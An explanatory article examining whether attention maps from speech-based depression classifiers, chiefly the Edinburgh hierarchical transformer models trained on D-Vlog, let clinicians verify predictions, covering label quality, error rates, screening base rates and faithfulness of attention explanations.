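# Checking speech-based depression predictions with attention maps

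## Depression screening from speech and what verifying a prediction means

Speech-based depression screening uses a recording of someone talking to estimate whether that person is likely to be depressed. A program takes the recording, often with a transcript, and returns the label "depressed" or "not depressed". Some programs add a map that marks the sentences, words and stretches of sound that counted most towards the label. Without the map, a clinician can't tell what the label was based on.

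Deng, Luz and de la Fuente Garcia (2023), in *Hierarchical Attention Interpretation*, built a program of this kind at the University of Edinburgh. They claimed that its attention maps "allow clinicians to verify the validity of predictions", and that this would help to bring such tools into clinics. The claim is attractive and rather ambitious. How ambitious it is depends on what a clinician would have to check, which in turn depends on what depression is and how anyone knows that a person has it.

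### How clinicians and researchers establish depression

In a depressive episode, low mood or a loss of pleasure and interest lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, according to the World Health Organization's *Depression*. Sleep and appetite may change, and people may feel tired, worthless or hopeless.

Clinicians diagnose depression mostly by asking questions. *Depression*, a review in *The Lancet* by Malhi, Bell and colleagues (2026), describes diagnosis as eliciting the symptoms, judging how badly they impair the person's life, and charting their course over time. A diagnosis requires at least five symptoms, present most of the time for two weeks. Patients seldom mention sadness first. They complain of pain, fatigue or bad sleep, and the doctor has to think of depression and ask about the other symptoms. One appointment may not be enough, so the doctor may ask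 the patient to keep a record of mood, sleep and activity. The doctor may also speak to a partner or relative and check for medical causes such as anaemia or an underactive thyroid. A recording of someone's voice contains very little of this evidence.

Researchers who need a diagnosis for every participant use standard interviews, which Levis, Benedetti and colleagues divide into two types in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*. In a semi-structured interview, a clinician asks set questions, adds others where they seem useful, and judges whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, someone without clinical training reads a script word for word.

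Interviews take time and trained staff, and most past work on depressed speech has used questionnaires instead, according to *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026). The PHQ-8, the eight-question form of the Patient Health Questionnaire, is widely used. It covers low mood, loss of pleasure, poor sleep, fatigue, appetite, low self-worth or guilt, concentration, and slowed or restless movement, according to *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023*. People report how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 24. Researchers often treat 10 or more as "depressed". The PHQ-9 adds a question about thoughts of death and self-harm, but leaving it out changes little. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2019) pooled 54 studies in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* and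 found a correlation of 0.996 between the two totals.

A score of 10 is not a diagnosis. Someone who sleeps badly and feels exhausted nearly every day (3 points each), and who eats poorly and can't concentrate on more than half the days (2 points each), reaches 10 without any low mood or loss of pleasure. The symptom-count rule in *PHQ-8 Days* would not class that person as depressed, because it requires at least one of those two core symptoms. Such cases seem to be rare. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) analysed a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans, of whom 17,040 scored 10 or more. By the symptom-count rule, 49.7% of those high scorers had major depression and 23.9% had another depressive disorder. Another 22.8% had low mood or loss of pleasure but didn't meet the criteria for either, and only 3.5% had no sign of depression. But the rule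 uses answers to the same questionnaire, so we can't tell from the survey what an independent interviewer would have concluded.

The cut-off of 10 has also been checked against semi-structured interviews. In a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues, which the German study cites, it flagged 86% of people whom the interview found to have major depression and correctly cleared 86% of the rest. About one in eight participants in the pooled studies had major depression. Among 1,000 such people, the cut-off would flag roughly 108 with major depression and 122 without it, so more than half of those flagged would not have it.

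A classifier trained on PHQ-8 labels learns to predict questionnaire scores, and researchers call its prediction correct when it matches a score. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) considered this serious enough that their review, *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, excludes every study that relied on self-report alone. (The Edinburgh group used videos labelled by trained annotators instead of interviews or the PHQ-8.) A clinician who wants to verify a prediction presumably cares about the patient's condition, not their questionnaire score.

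### Why anyone would listen for it

Much of the appeal of speech-based screening is practical. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 75% of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no treatment, and the interviews that could identify them require clinicians, who are already scarce. Speech is inexpensive to record, and people talk anyway. *Multimodal AI for Same-Session Estimation of PHQ-9 Screen-Positive Status* describes the intended use as opportunistic, meaning that a program would use a conversation already taking place rather than replace the questionnaire with an extra interview.

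There are also reasons to expect depression to affect speech. *SpeechDx* (2026), a collection of test tasks for clinical speech programs, places depression's effect at the first stage of speaking, when a person decides what to say and how much to elaborate. Answers get shorter, speech slows down, and pitch varies less. Depression can also affect movement, and speaking requires delicate movements. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* describes one proposed mechanism, in which low arousal and poorer coordination of the muscles of the larynx lead to irregular vibration of the vocal folds and a weaker voice.

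*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviews 68 studies. Those on depression generally found slower and quieter speech, more or longer pauses, flatter intonation, and more self-focused and less positive language. The findings were not uniform, and they describe tendencies across groups. An individual may speak slowly because of a bad night or because they have always spoken that way.

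Malhi and colleagues warn that screening tools used alone both miss serious illness and overdiagnose depression, and they call for a clinical evaluation alongside them. A "depressed" label from a speech program is therefore best treated as a reason to ask more questions. The attention map is meant to help the clinician decide how much weight to give the label.

### One recording inside a transformer

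Take an invented recording, about fifteen seconds long, of a man telling a nurse how he has been:

> I moved to a new flat in March. I'm not sleeping, and I can't get started on anything. My sister rings me most evenings after work.

He pauses for two seconds before "started", and a refrigerator hums in the background throughout.

A program like the Edinburgh one uses two versions of the recording. The first is a Mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other (spaced roughly as people hear it), and energy shown as brightness. The man's voice appears as a stack of bright bands, the pause as a dark gap, and the hum as a faint line near the bottom. The program cuts this picture into small patches. The second version is a transcript made by speech-recognition software. The program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

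Both go into transformers, which are neural networks that hold a list of numbers, called a representation, for each position in the input and update these lists layer by layer. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) describes the transformer's central mechanism, self-attention, as a way for a model to weigh the importance of different words in a sequence. When the network updates the representation of "started", it mixes in information from the other tokens, and an attention weight between 0 and 1 sets how much it draws on each. It might give "can't" a weight of 0.4 and "flat" a weight near 0. The updated representation of "started" then also contains information from "can't", which is useful for the prediction but makes it harder to attribute that prediction to single words.

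Each layer has several attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. One head might link "started" to "can't", while another might link "started" to "sleeping".

The program must produce one answer for the whole recording, so its designers add an extra position, the [CLS] token, that corresponds to no word or sound. This token gathers information from the other positions, and the classifier uses its final representation. The Edinburgh model does this first within each sentence and then across sentences, so at the upper level the man's recording has only four positions: the [CLS] token and one for each of the three sentences. Suppose that in one head the [CLS] token gives a weight of 0.5 to the second sentence, 0.2 to each of the other two, and 0.1 to itself.

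These weights show where the [CLS] token draws its information from, but not whether that information pushed the score towards "depressed" or away from it. Finding the direction requires a gradient. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a guide for psychiatric researchers, explains a gradient as the change in a model's behaviour that follows a small change in some value. If raising the weight on the second sentence from 0.50 to 0.51, with the other weights fixed, raises the depression score by 0.03, the gradient is 0.03 divided by 0.01, or 3. If the same increase in the third sentence's weight lowers the score by 0.01, its gradient is −1. In the running network the weights of a position add up to one, so no weight could change by itself, but the calculation treats each as if it could. Deng and colleagues multiply weights by gradients and accumulate the results over the layers, which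 gives every sentence, token and patch a relevancy score.

Suppose the label is "depressed" and the finished attention map highlights the second sentence most strongly. Within that sentence, it highlights the words "not", "sleeping" and "can't", along with a few patches of sound around "started".

### Four things a clinician might be verifying

To most clinicians that map would look sensible. But "verify" could mean several different things here, and they come apart:

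1. Did the model use what the map highlights?
2. Can a clinician tell what the highlighted material is?
3. Is it a valid sign of depression in this person?
4. Does seeing it help the clinician separate right predictions from wrong ones?

Whether the model used the highlighted material is a fact about the program. It might have given the same label if the man had never mentioned sleep, because many of the depressed speakers in the training data may have recorded themselves in kitchens and the model may have picked up the hum. Sheu warns that neural networks can predict accurately from such "peripheral" features, which correlate with the label but have no scientific meaning. Looking at the map can't rule this out, so someone has to experiment on the model.

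Identifying the highlighted material seems easy when it is the words "not sleeping", but it is harder with sound. A bright patch around the word "started" covers a moment in time and a range of frequencies, and the clinician can't tell from it whether the pitch mattered, or the loudness, or simply that he was speaking then.

Recognising a cue also doesn't make it valid. Uy and colleagues observe in their review that a feature can be easy to interpret but weakly validated. This man's bad sleep could be a symptom of depression, or it could be caused by the main road outside his new flat. The map may prompt the nurse to look into this, but it can't show which explanation is right. To find out, the nurse has to ask him how long he has slept badly, whether he still enjoys anything, and what else has changed.

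The last question is whether the maps help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, so testing it requires both kinds. Suppose the program labels two men "depressed", one correctly and one wrongly because of traffic noise, and produces much the same map for both. The nurse would find both maps reasonable and accept both labels. An explanation, however clear, does not help her verify predictions if it makes her equally confident in right and wrong ones.

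### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two standard terms in research on explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. The first of the four questions is about faithfulness. The nurse is judging plausibility when she looks at the map and finds it sensible.

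An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, or the reverse. Suppose the refrigerator's hum drove the label. A map that highlights "not sleeping" is then plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights a thin strip along the bottom of the spectrogram, and none of the words, is faithful but looks absurd to the nurse. The faithful map is much more useful to her because it gives her a reason to distrust the label, whereas the plausible one would have reassured her about a prediction based on refrigerator noise.

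Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The same concern probably applies in a clinic.

A faithful map shows the grounds a model used for its decision, even if those grounds are medically wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates an accurate description of how a model decided from the proper grounds for the decision.

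Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. If ten psychiatrists approve of an attention map, their approval is therefore evidence only that the map is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to scoring explanations against what a human thinks the model should have used, since a good method must explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

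Measuring whether clinicians do better with the maps would answer the fourth question, which is arguably the one patients should care about, but not the first. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the explanations that look better, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. Applied to the man's recording, such a system would highlight "flat" and "evenings" for a correct label and the comma for an incorrect one. A nurse could do well with it for years and still be wrong every time she told a patient what the label was based on.

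Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. They don't require perfect faithfulness because any explanation loses something by simplifying the model, and it is nearly always possible to find an input on which a method fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same definitions and graded view, and adds that a check must be capable of refuting the explanation. This requirement also applies to a nurse using an attention map, since looking at the map is a check only if some possible map would have led her to reject the label.

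## The speech transformers being explained and the errors they make

Checking a program's labels requires knowing roughly how often they are wrong and in which direction. The Edinburgh group has published two classifiers, one that uses words and sound and a later one that uses only sound. Both were trained on YouTube videos, and how those videos were labelled explains a good deal about the results.

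### The 2023 model, sentence by sentence

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, transcribes the recording and marks when each word starts and ends. Deng and colleagues split the transcript into natural sentences, mostly of more than seven words, and used these times to cut out the matching audio, which averages about 4.9 seconds per sentence. The invented recording of the man and the nurse would give three pairs of text and audio. His pause before "started" would be kept because it falls inside a sentence. Silence between sentences is presumably lost, which is a drawback because longer pauses are one of the reported signs of depression.

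Two networks process each pair. BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text, turns the words into representations, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) does the same for the patches of the spectrogram. Deng and colleagues used pretrained versions of both because a few hundred recordings are far too few to teach a network English from scratch.

A cross-attention module with eight blocks then combines the words and sound. Each word token can attend to patches of sound as well as to other words, so the representation of "started" can include information about the silence before it. Only the text's [CLS] token passes to the next stage, so sound can affect the label only through the text representation.

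The speech-level stage is a six-layer transformer that combines the sentences in order. It turns the final state of its own [CLS] token into two scores, one for "depressed" and one for "normal".

The model uses only the first 42 sentences of each recording, about three and a half minutes at 4.9 seconds per sentence, because more would not fit in the graphics processor's memory. A speaker can therefore be labelled "depressed" because of something the model never receives, such as a first mention of antidepressants in the eighth minute.

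### The trouble with labelling every sentence

Long recordings are awkward to process, so many researchers cut them into short segments and train on those. The segments need labels but are rarely labelled individually. *Enhancing Segment-Based Speech Emotion Recognition by Deep Self-Learning* (2021) describes the usual solution in the related field of emotion recognition, which is to give each segment the label of the whole utterance.

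Suppose the man in the invented recording is depressed. A segment-level model would then train on three examples labelled "depressed", including "My sister rings me most evenings after work". Many people who aren't depressed say such things, so the model has to learn either that mentioning a sister is a sign of depression or that this example is an exception. Large networks can do both, since they can memorise the wrong labels in their training data, and they then do worse on new recordings. These wrong labels are called segment-level labelling noise, and the Edinburgh models avoid them by making one prediction per person and learning which sentences matter.

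In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested whether this helped by training a baseline without the speech-level stage. The baseline labelled each sentence separately and classified a speaker as depressed if more than half of the sentences were labelled as depressed. It did clearly worse than the full model. But the full model also has six more layers, and it can use the order of the sentences and combine weak evidence from several of them. A majority vote also ignores how confident the baseline was about each sentence. Labelling noise probably accounts for part of the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

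### The 2025 model, which uses only sound

Deng, Luz and de la Fuente Garcia (2025), in *An interpretable speech foundation model for depression detection*, dropped BERT and the cross-attention module. Whisper still finds the sentence boundaries, but the classifier receives no text. A version of AST processes each sentence's spectrogram in vertical strips that cover all frequencies and are each about a fiftieth of a second wide. A six-layer speech-level stage then combines the sentences as before. The researchers left AST's first nine layers unchanged and retrained the last three from random starting values.

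The limit of 42 sentences remains, and the program also cuts off each sentence's spectrogram after about ten seconds. Sentences last 5.5 seconds on average, but the standard deviation is 13.5 seconds, so some must lose most of their length.

Here too the group trained a segment-level version for comparison. They measured both models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The speech-level model reached 0.772 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.846) and the segment-level model 0.714 (0.629 to 0.796). The intervals overlap a good deal, but a test that accounts for both models scoring the same recordings gave a p-value of 0.013 for the difference.

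Both figures are probably too high because Deng and colleagues used no separate test set. They stopped training once the error on the development set no longer fell, then reported the models' performance on that same set. They acknowledge that this may make the estimates overly optimistic, and say they wanted to compare long and short speech rather than beat previous results.

### How a video came to be "depressed"

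The recordings come from D-Vlog, a collection of YouTube video diaries that Yoon, Kang and colleagues built and described in *D-vlog* (2022). They searched for videos posted between January 2020 and January 2021, using phrases such as "depression vlog" and "my depression diary" for one group, and phrases such as "daily vlog", "haul vlog" (people showing what they have bought) and "get ready with me" for the other. They then downloaded 2,000 videos at random from each group.

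Four college students labelled the videos after some training with written criteria and sample videos. Each received 1,000 videos, kept only those in which a single person spoke to the camera, and watched these with automatic transcripts. A video counted as a depression vlog if the speaker described current symptoms, for instance by mentioning suicidal thoughts or a switch to new medication. Descriptions of a bad day or of a past depression that the speaker had overcome did not count. This left 555 depression and 406 non-depression videos by 816 speakers.

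Four students labeled 1,000 videos each. No clinician examined the people in the videos, and no one filled in a questionnaire. Only one student labeled each video, so we can't calculate how often two of them would have disagreed. The survey *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) raises the concern that the labels may be unreliable because the students lacked expertise. For LMVD, a later collection of video diaries, volunteers labeled the videos and clinicians verified the labels, according to *Uncovering Latent Depression Severity for Binary Depression Detection via Advantage-weighting Ranking* (2026).

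The bigger problem with D-Vlog's labels is that the students, who may well have been careful, were asked to label a video "depressed" if the person said on camera that they were currently depressed, or something close to it. A severely depressed person who films a cheerful shopping video without mentioning their depression counts as normal. A program that reads the transcript has nearly the same evidence the students used, so it can score well by predicting their decisions.

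*DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of how well a system can predict the students' labels from transcripts alone. It uses a general-purpose language model with no training on depression labels. Its predictions matched the students' labels for 89.6% of the D-Vlog videos when it was given only the transcripts, but for 57.1% when it was given only the sound, about what one would get by calling every video depressed.

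Keywords explain only some of this. When Zhu and colleagues removed explicit depression-related terms from the transcripts, the accuracy of the full system, which also uses audio and video, fell from 92.4% to 90.2%. Removing every sentence that contained such a term lowered it to 86.9%, and the share of depression vlogs the system found fell from 93.7% to 82.7%. People who talk about their depression for ten minutes presumably reveal it in other sentences too. The system also made errors specific to reading transcripts. It sometimes treated a general remark about other people's depression as the speaker disclosing their own, and it treated background song lyrics as the speaker's words.

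Yoon and colleagues intended their collection for research on voice and face and released only measurements of these, so the Edinburgh group obtained the video addresses and downloaded the sound themselves. Yoon and colleagues' model reached an F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error into one number, of 58.6% from sound alone and 63.5% from sound and face together. Voices in D-Vlog seem to differ between the two groups, but much less clearly than the words do.

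### Counting the errors

By 2023 some of the videos had disappeared from YouTube, and Deng and colleagues excluded those longer than 15 minutes, which left 637 recordings. They tested the model on 69 of these, 37 labelled "depressed" and 32 "normal". They reported a precision of 0.854 (the share of flagged recordings that were labelled "depressed"), a recall of 0.947 (the share of "depressed" recordings that the model flagged), and an F1 of 0.897, compared with 0.768 for the baseline.

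The paper doesn't give the number of errors, but it can be inferred from the printed scores. If the model flagged 41 recordings and was right about 35 of them, precision is 35/41, or 0.854, and F1 is 0.897. Recall would be 35/37, which rounds to 0.946 rather than the printed 0.947, but no other count comes as close on all three figures. So the model probably missed two depressed speakers, raised six false alarms, and correctly cleared the other 26 normal speakers. The same reasoning gives the baseline 30 correct flags and 11 false alarms, though these counts match its scores a little less closely.

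The full model's advantage therefore amounts to about ten recordings. Chance can strongly affect results from samples this small. Six false alarms among 32 normal speakers is a rate of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 35%.

Deng and colleagues compared acoustic features between speakers the 2025 model classified correctly, 60 true positives and 41 true negatives. The development set had 73 depressed and 69 normal recordings. If the 60 and 41 include all the correct predictions, the model missed 13 depressed speakers and raised 28 false alarms. That means about a third of its 88 depression flags were wrong.

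| Model | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Normal, flagged | Normal, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, words and sound | 35 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 2023 baseline, one label per sentence | 30 | 7 | 11 | 21 |
| 2025, sound only | 60 | 13 | 28 | 41 |

Overall, the 2023 model classified 88% of its recordings correctly and the 2025 model 71%. The recordings differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy would be expected to drop without transcripts, since the dataset's labels depend on what people say. An accuracy of 71% is respectable for the field. Among the trained systems that Zhu and colleagues list for D-Vlog, the best accuracy published between 2024 and 2026 is 73%. Most of those systems presumably had no transcripts either, given what Yoon and colleagues released.

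A clinician would most want to see the maps for the errors. Deng and colleagues illustrated the 2023 method with a single recording, drawn at random from the true positives, and published no maps for the eight errors. Their 2025 acoustic comparison also covers only correct predictions. They suggest that future work could document which acoustic features a system relies on when it raises a false alarm or misses someone with depression, so that clinicians would know when to be suspicious of its predictions.

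### What a flag would mean in screening

About half of the speakers in these test sets were labelled depressed, but Deng and colleagues quote a World Health Organization estimate that 5% of adults have depression. At that lower rate, false alarms become the main problem.

If the 2025 model made errors at the same rates as on its development set, then in a group of 1,000 adults, 50 of them depressed, it would flag 41 of the depressed people (60/73) and 386 of the other 950 (28/69). About one in ten of the 427 people flagged would be depressed. The model would classify 605 of the 1,000 correctly, whereas a program that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly but identify none of the depressed people.

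Given its detection and false-alarm rates, the 2023 model would flag 47 depressed people and 178 others, so about one flag in five would be correct. Because of uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone, the true share could be anywhere from one in eight to one in three.

Nobody has observed these calculated results in a clinic. Video diaries are also a poor stand-in for a screening population. The patients in a doctor's waiting room who aren't depressed include people who are bereaved, anxious or sleepless, and they are harder to tell from depressed patients than a vlogger showing new shoes is. Depressed patients often don't mention their depression, as Malhi and colleagues point out, whereas D-Vlog counted speakers as depressed because they talked about it. The error rates in a clinic would probably be higher, particularly for the model that uses the speaker's words.

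Still, a screening tool can be useful when most of its flags are wrong, if someone can easily tell which ones are right. The attention map would need to help with this, so that a nurse who sees ten flagged patients can find the one who is depressed.

### New speakers and new datasets

Some much higher accuracies in this field come from mistakenly including the same speakers in both the training and test data. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* using DAIC-WOZ, a set of recorded interviews with PHQ-8 labels. They trained the same network twice, on the same number of speech segments each time, and tested it on the same 38 people. When about a seventh of the training segments came from those 38 people, accuracy was 97.7%. When none did, it fell to 58.7%. The first network could also identify the speaker of a test segment 91% of the time, so it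 had apparently learned which label went with each voice.

Both Edinburgh models are fairly safe from this, because Deng and colleagues kept all videos from one YouTube account on the same side of the split. But new speakers from the same collection are an easier test than speakers from a different one. In 2022, Yoon and colleagues ran the harder test by training their sound-and-face model on D-Vlog and testing it on 38 interviews from DAIC-WOZ. It reached an F1 of 57.7%, against 55.5% for the same model trained on DAIC-WOZ, and they concluded that D-Vlog provides the more useful training data. Their recall figures work out to 21 correct answers out of 38 for the model trained on D-Vlog and 20 for the one trained on DAIC-WOZ. A difference of one interview is weak evidence for their conclusion, and both results are close to chance.

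The most thorough recent evidence comes from *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026). The researchers combined five collections of depression recordings in English, Italian and Mandarin, with 590 speakers. They tried six ways of representing speech as numbers, five of them based on large pre-trained speech networks. When they mixed the collections and tested on speakers left out of training, AUCs were between 0.63 and 0.73. When they left out one whole collection at a time and tested on that, AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

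Polak and colleagues traced much of the gap to differences in the share of depressed speakers between collections. That share ranged from 11% to 52%, and a program could identify a recording's collection from its sound with at least 97.5% accuracy. A predictor given only the collection gets an AUC of 0.697 on the mixed data. When they thinned out the collections until each had about the same share of depressed speakers, the gap for one of the speech networks shrank from 0.206 to 0.023.

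They used simple classifiers on fixed features, and they note that systems with retrained networks, such as the Edinburgh models, may behave differently. The collections also differ in language, task and definition of depression, so this was a severe test. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports better results for models that combine speech and text. Those trained on English collections mostly kept F1 scores above 70 to 80% on other datasets, while those trained on small or unusual collections transferred badly. But that result pools depression with Alzheimer's disease, which affects language in more obvious ways, so it only modestly supports depression screening. Deng and colleagues left testing their 2025 method on clinical recordings such as DAIC-WOZ to future work.

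## What raw attention weights show about a prediction

The easiest way to make an attention map is to colour each word by its attention weight. The network already computes these weights, so the map takes almost no extra computation, and it usually looks sensible. Many researchers present such maps as explanations. The Edinburgh group first multiplies the weights by gradients to address problems with using the weights alone.

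### Coloured words in two systems

In *Explainable depression detection with multi-aspect features using a hybrid deep learning model*, Zogan, Razzak and colleagues (2022) built a classifier for Twitter users. They used data on 4,208 people. An earlier team had labelled about half of them as depressed, based on their tweets.

Zogan and colleagues' hierarchical attention network gives every word in a tweet an attention weight and uses these weights to average the words into one representation of the tweet. It then weights and averages the tweets in the same way to represent the user. The map colours words and tweets by their weights. The researchers write that tweets with high weights "likely explain why a user is depressed", but a tweet can at most explain why the classifier returned the label, not why the user is depressed.

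Zogan and colleagues illustrate the method with one user. The tweet with the highest weight begins "One in four experience mental illness", and its words "mental" and "illness" get the highest weights. The tweet reads like a statistic from an awareness campaign. A charity or a psychiatric nurse could have posted it, and it contains nothing about the writer's own mood or sleep. Perhaps depressed people post such tweets more often, but Zogan and colleagues present the map as a success mainly because the tweet is about mental illness.

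The map also leaves out part of the input. The classifier receives other information about each user, such as posting times, emojis, and how often they mention symptoms or antidepressants, but this information bypasses the attention layers and so gets no weights. Adding it raised the F1 score from 0.839 to 0.893, so it must affect some of the labels. Even if the classifier labelled someone depressed because they tweet at four in the morning, the map would still colour some words.

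The more recent *SleepDepNet* (Kumar, Sangwan and Sharma, 2026) classifies Reddit posts by how well the writer sleeps and how negative the post is. It makes the stronger claim that highlighting the key words "validates the model's reasoning". For a post by someone who couldn't sleep, the map highlights "awake all night".

This is less impressive given how the posts were labelled. Kumar and colleagues first labelled their 50,000 posts with keyword rules. Words such as "tired", "insomnia" and "awake all night" indicated poor sleep, while "refreshed" and "well-rested" indicated good sleep. ChatGPT then reviewed 10,000 of the labels, and two people independently labelled a subset. A network trained on such labels can do very well by finding the keywords. The map may faithfully show that the network has recovered the labelling rule, but that hardly validates its reasoning about sleep. The system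 reached an AUC of 1.00 on both tasks. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to clear differences in language between the classes, which we would expect if keywords had largely defined the classes.

They also report that removing the attention mechanism lowered the combined F1 from 0.88 to 0.84. So attention helps the system classify posts, but its weights may not explain individual labels. Neither group tested whether removing the highlighted words changes the label.

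### What a weight leaves out

The problem is clearest in the simplest kind of attention classifier, in which one attention layer averages the representations and a linear layer turns the average into a score. Apart from a constant, the score is a sum with one term for each position:

score = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here α is the attention weight of a position, and v is the score the classifier would give if that position had all the weight. A positive v pushes the score towards "depressed", and a negative v pushes it away. A raw attention map shows α but not v.

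In the invented recording from the first section, the man's second sentence ("I'm not sleeping...") had a weight of 0.5, and the sentences about his flat and his sister had weights of 0.2 each. Suppose their values of v are 3, 0 and −1, respectively. The second sentence then adds 1.5 to the score, the sentence about the flat adds nothing, and the one about his sister subtracts 0.2. A map of the raw weights would give the last two sentences the same colour, although one has no effect and the other counts against depression.

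Attention weights don't show whether a word raised or lowered a prediction. *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan, 2024), a survey of the field, lists this as a known limitation of attention-based explanations. For example, *AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) grades the severity of depression in Reddit posts, and words such as "disgustingly" still received attention in a post at the lowest level. We can't tell from the weights whether that word raised or lowered the severity estimate.

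Attention weights also add up to one, so every map has bright spots, even the map of a recording that contains nothing relevant. When nothing in the input is useful to a head, its weight in many transformers goes to an uninformative position, such as the first token, a separator or a full stop, which researchers call an attention sink. A sink can dominate a map but barely affect the prediction if its v is small. A sink with a weight of 0.7 and a v of 0.1 adds 0.07 to the score, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a v of 5 adds 0.5, about seven times as much. In a speech model, a stretch of silence could presumably become a sink, and a clinician who knows that depressed people pause for longer might mistake the bright patch for evidence.

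Averaging over heads can mislead as well, because later layers may rely heavily on one head's output and hardly use another's. If one head puts most of its weight on "flat" but has no effect on the predicted label, while another puts most of its weight on "sleeping" and determines the label, averaging the two makes the words look equally important.

The most serious problem is that each layer mixes information between positions. If each layer kept 70% of a position's content and took 30% from other positions, only about 12% of the content would have stayed in place through all six layers of a six-layer network. Real networks don't mix in fixed proportions, but a high weight on the position of "started" may still reflect information that came from "sleeping". SleepDepNet has this problem too, because it computes its weights after a recurrent network has read the whole post in both directions.

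### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether raw attention weights explain a model's predictions. They reasoned that if they do, the words with large weights should be the ones that other methods find important, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mostly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer.

To check the first expectation, they measured each word's importance in two other ways. They computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed, and they measured how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, a method called leave-one-out. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties,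 a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The table gives the average τ between attention weights and gradients for some of their datasets. Where there are two values, there is one for each class. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word before the attention layer without mixing in information from other words.

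| Text | Recurrent network | Network without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hospital discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Hospital discharge summaries, anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |

Attention weights agree only modestly with gradients in the recurrent networks, including on clinical text, and agree much better in models that don't mix information across words. Leave-one-out gave similar results to gradients for the recurrent networks. These two measures also agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. The gap between the two kinds of model suggests that mixing accounts for much of the disagreement. Attention weights seem to be a reasonable guide to words as long as each position still represents one word.

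To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights in trained networks. For a hostile film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the network gave the most weight to "waste" and returned 0.01, meaning strongly negative. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. They found a set that highlighted "was", and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

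They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. The formula above suggests how both maps could still give the same score. If the recurrent network has carried information about the reviewer's contempt to every position in the review, v is about the same at each one. Since the weights add up to one, any set of weights gives about the same score. The two maps may therefore point to the same information stored in two places, which is little help to a reader who sees "was" highlighted.

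Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of replacing them. Some of their networks were of the hierarchical type that Zogan and colleagues later used. They set a sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran only the final classification layer. This test is lenient because it ignores any mixing before the attention layer.

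The results partly supported attention. In the vast majority of cases, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the output more than removing a random one. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. Removing the top sentence also changed the hierarchical network's decision for only about 9% to 14% of documents, although the documents averaged just 4 to 16 sentences, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough for the decision. Similarly, if the man in the recording had also mentioned feeling hopeless, removing "not sleeping" might leave the label unchanged even though the model had used that phrase.

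They therefore removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight often did better than random order, but in many cases it did clearly worse than ranking by gradient. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient often did slightly better still.

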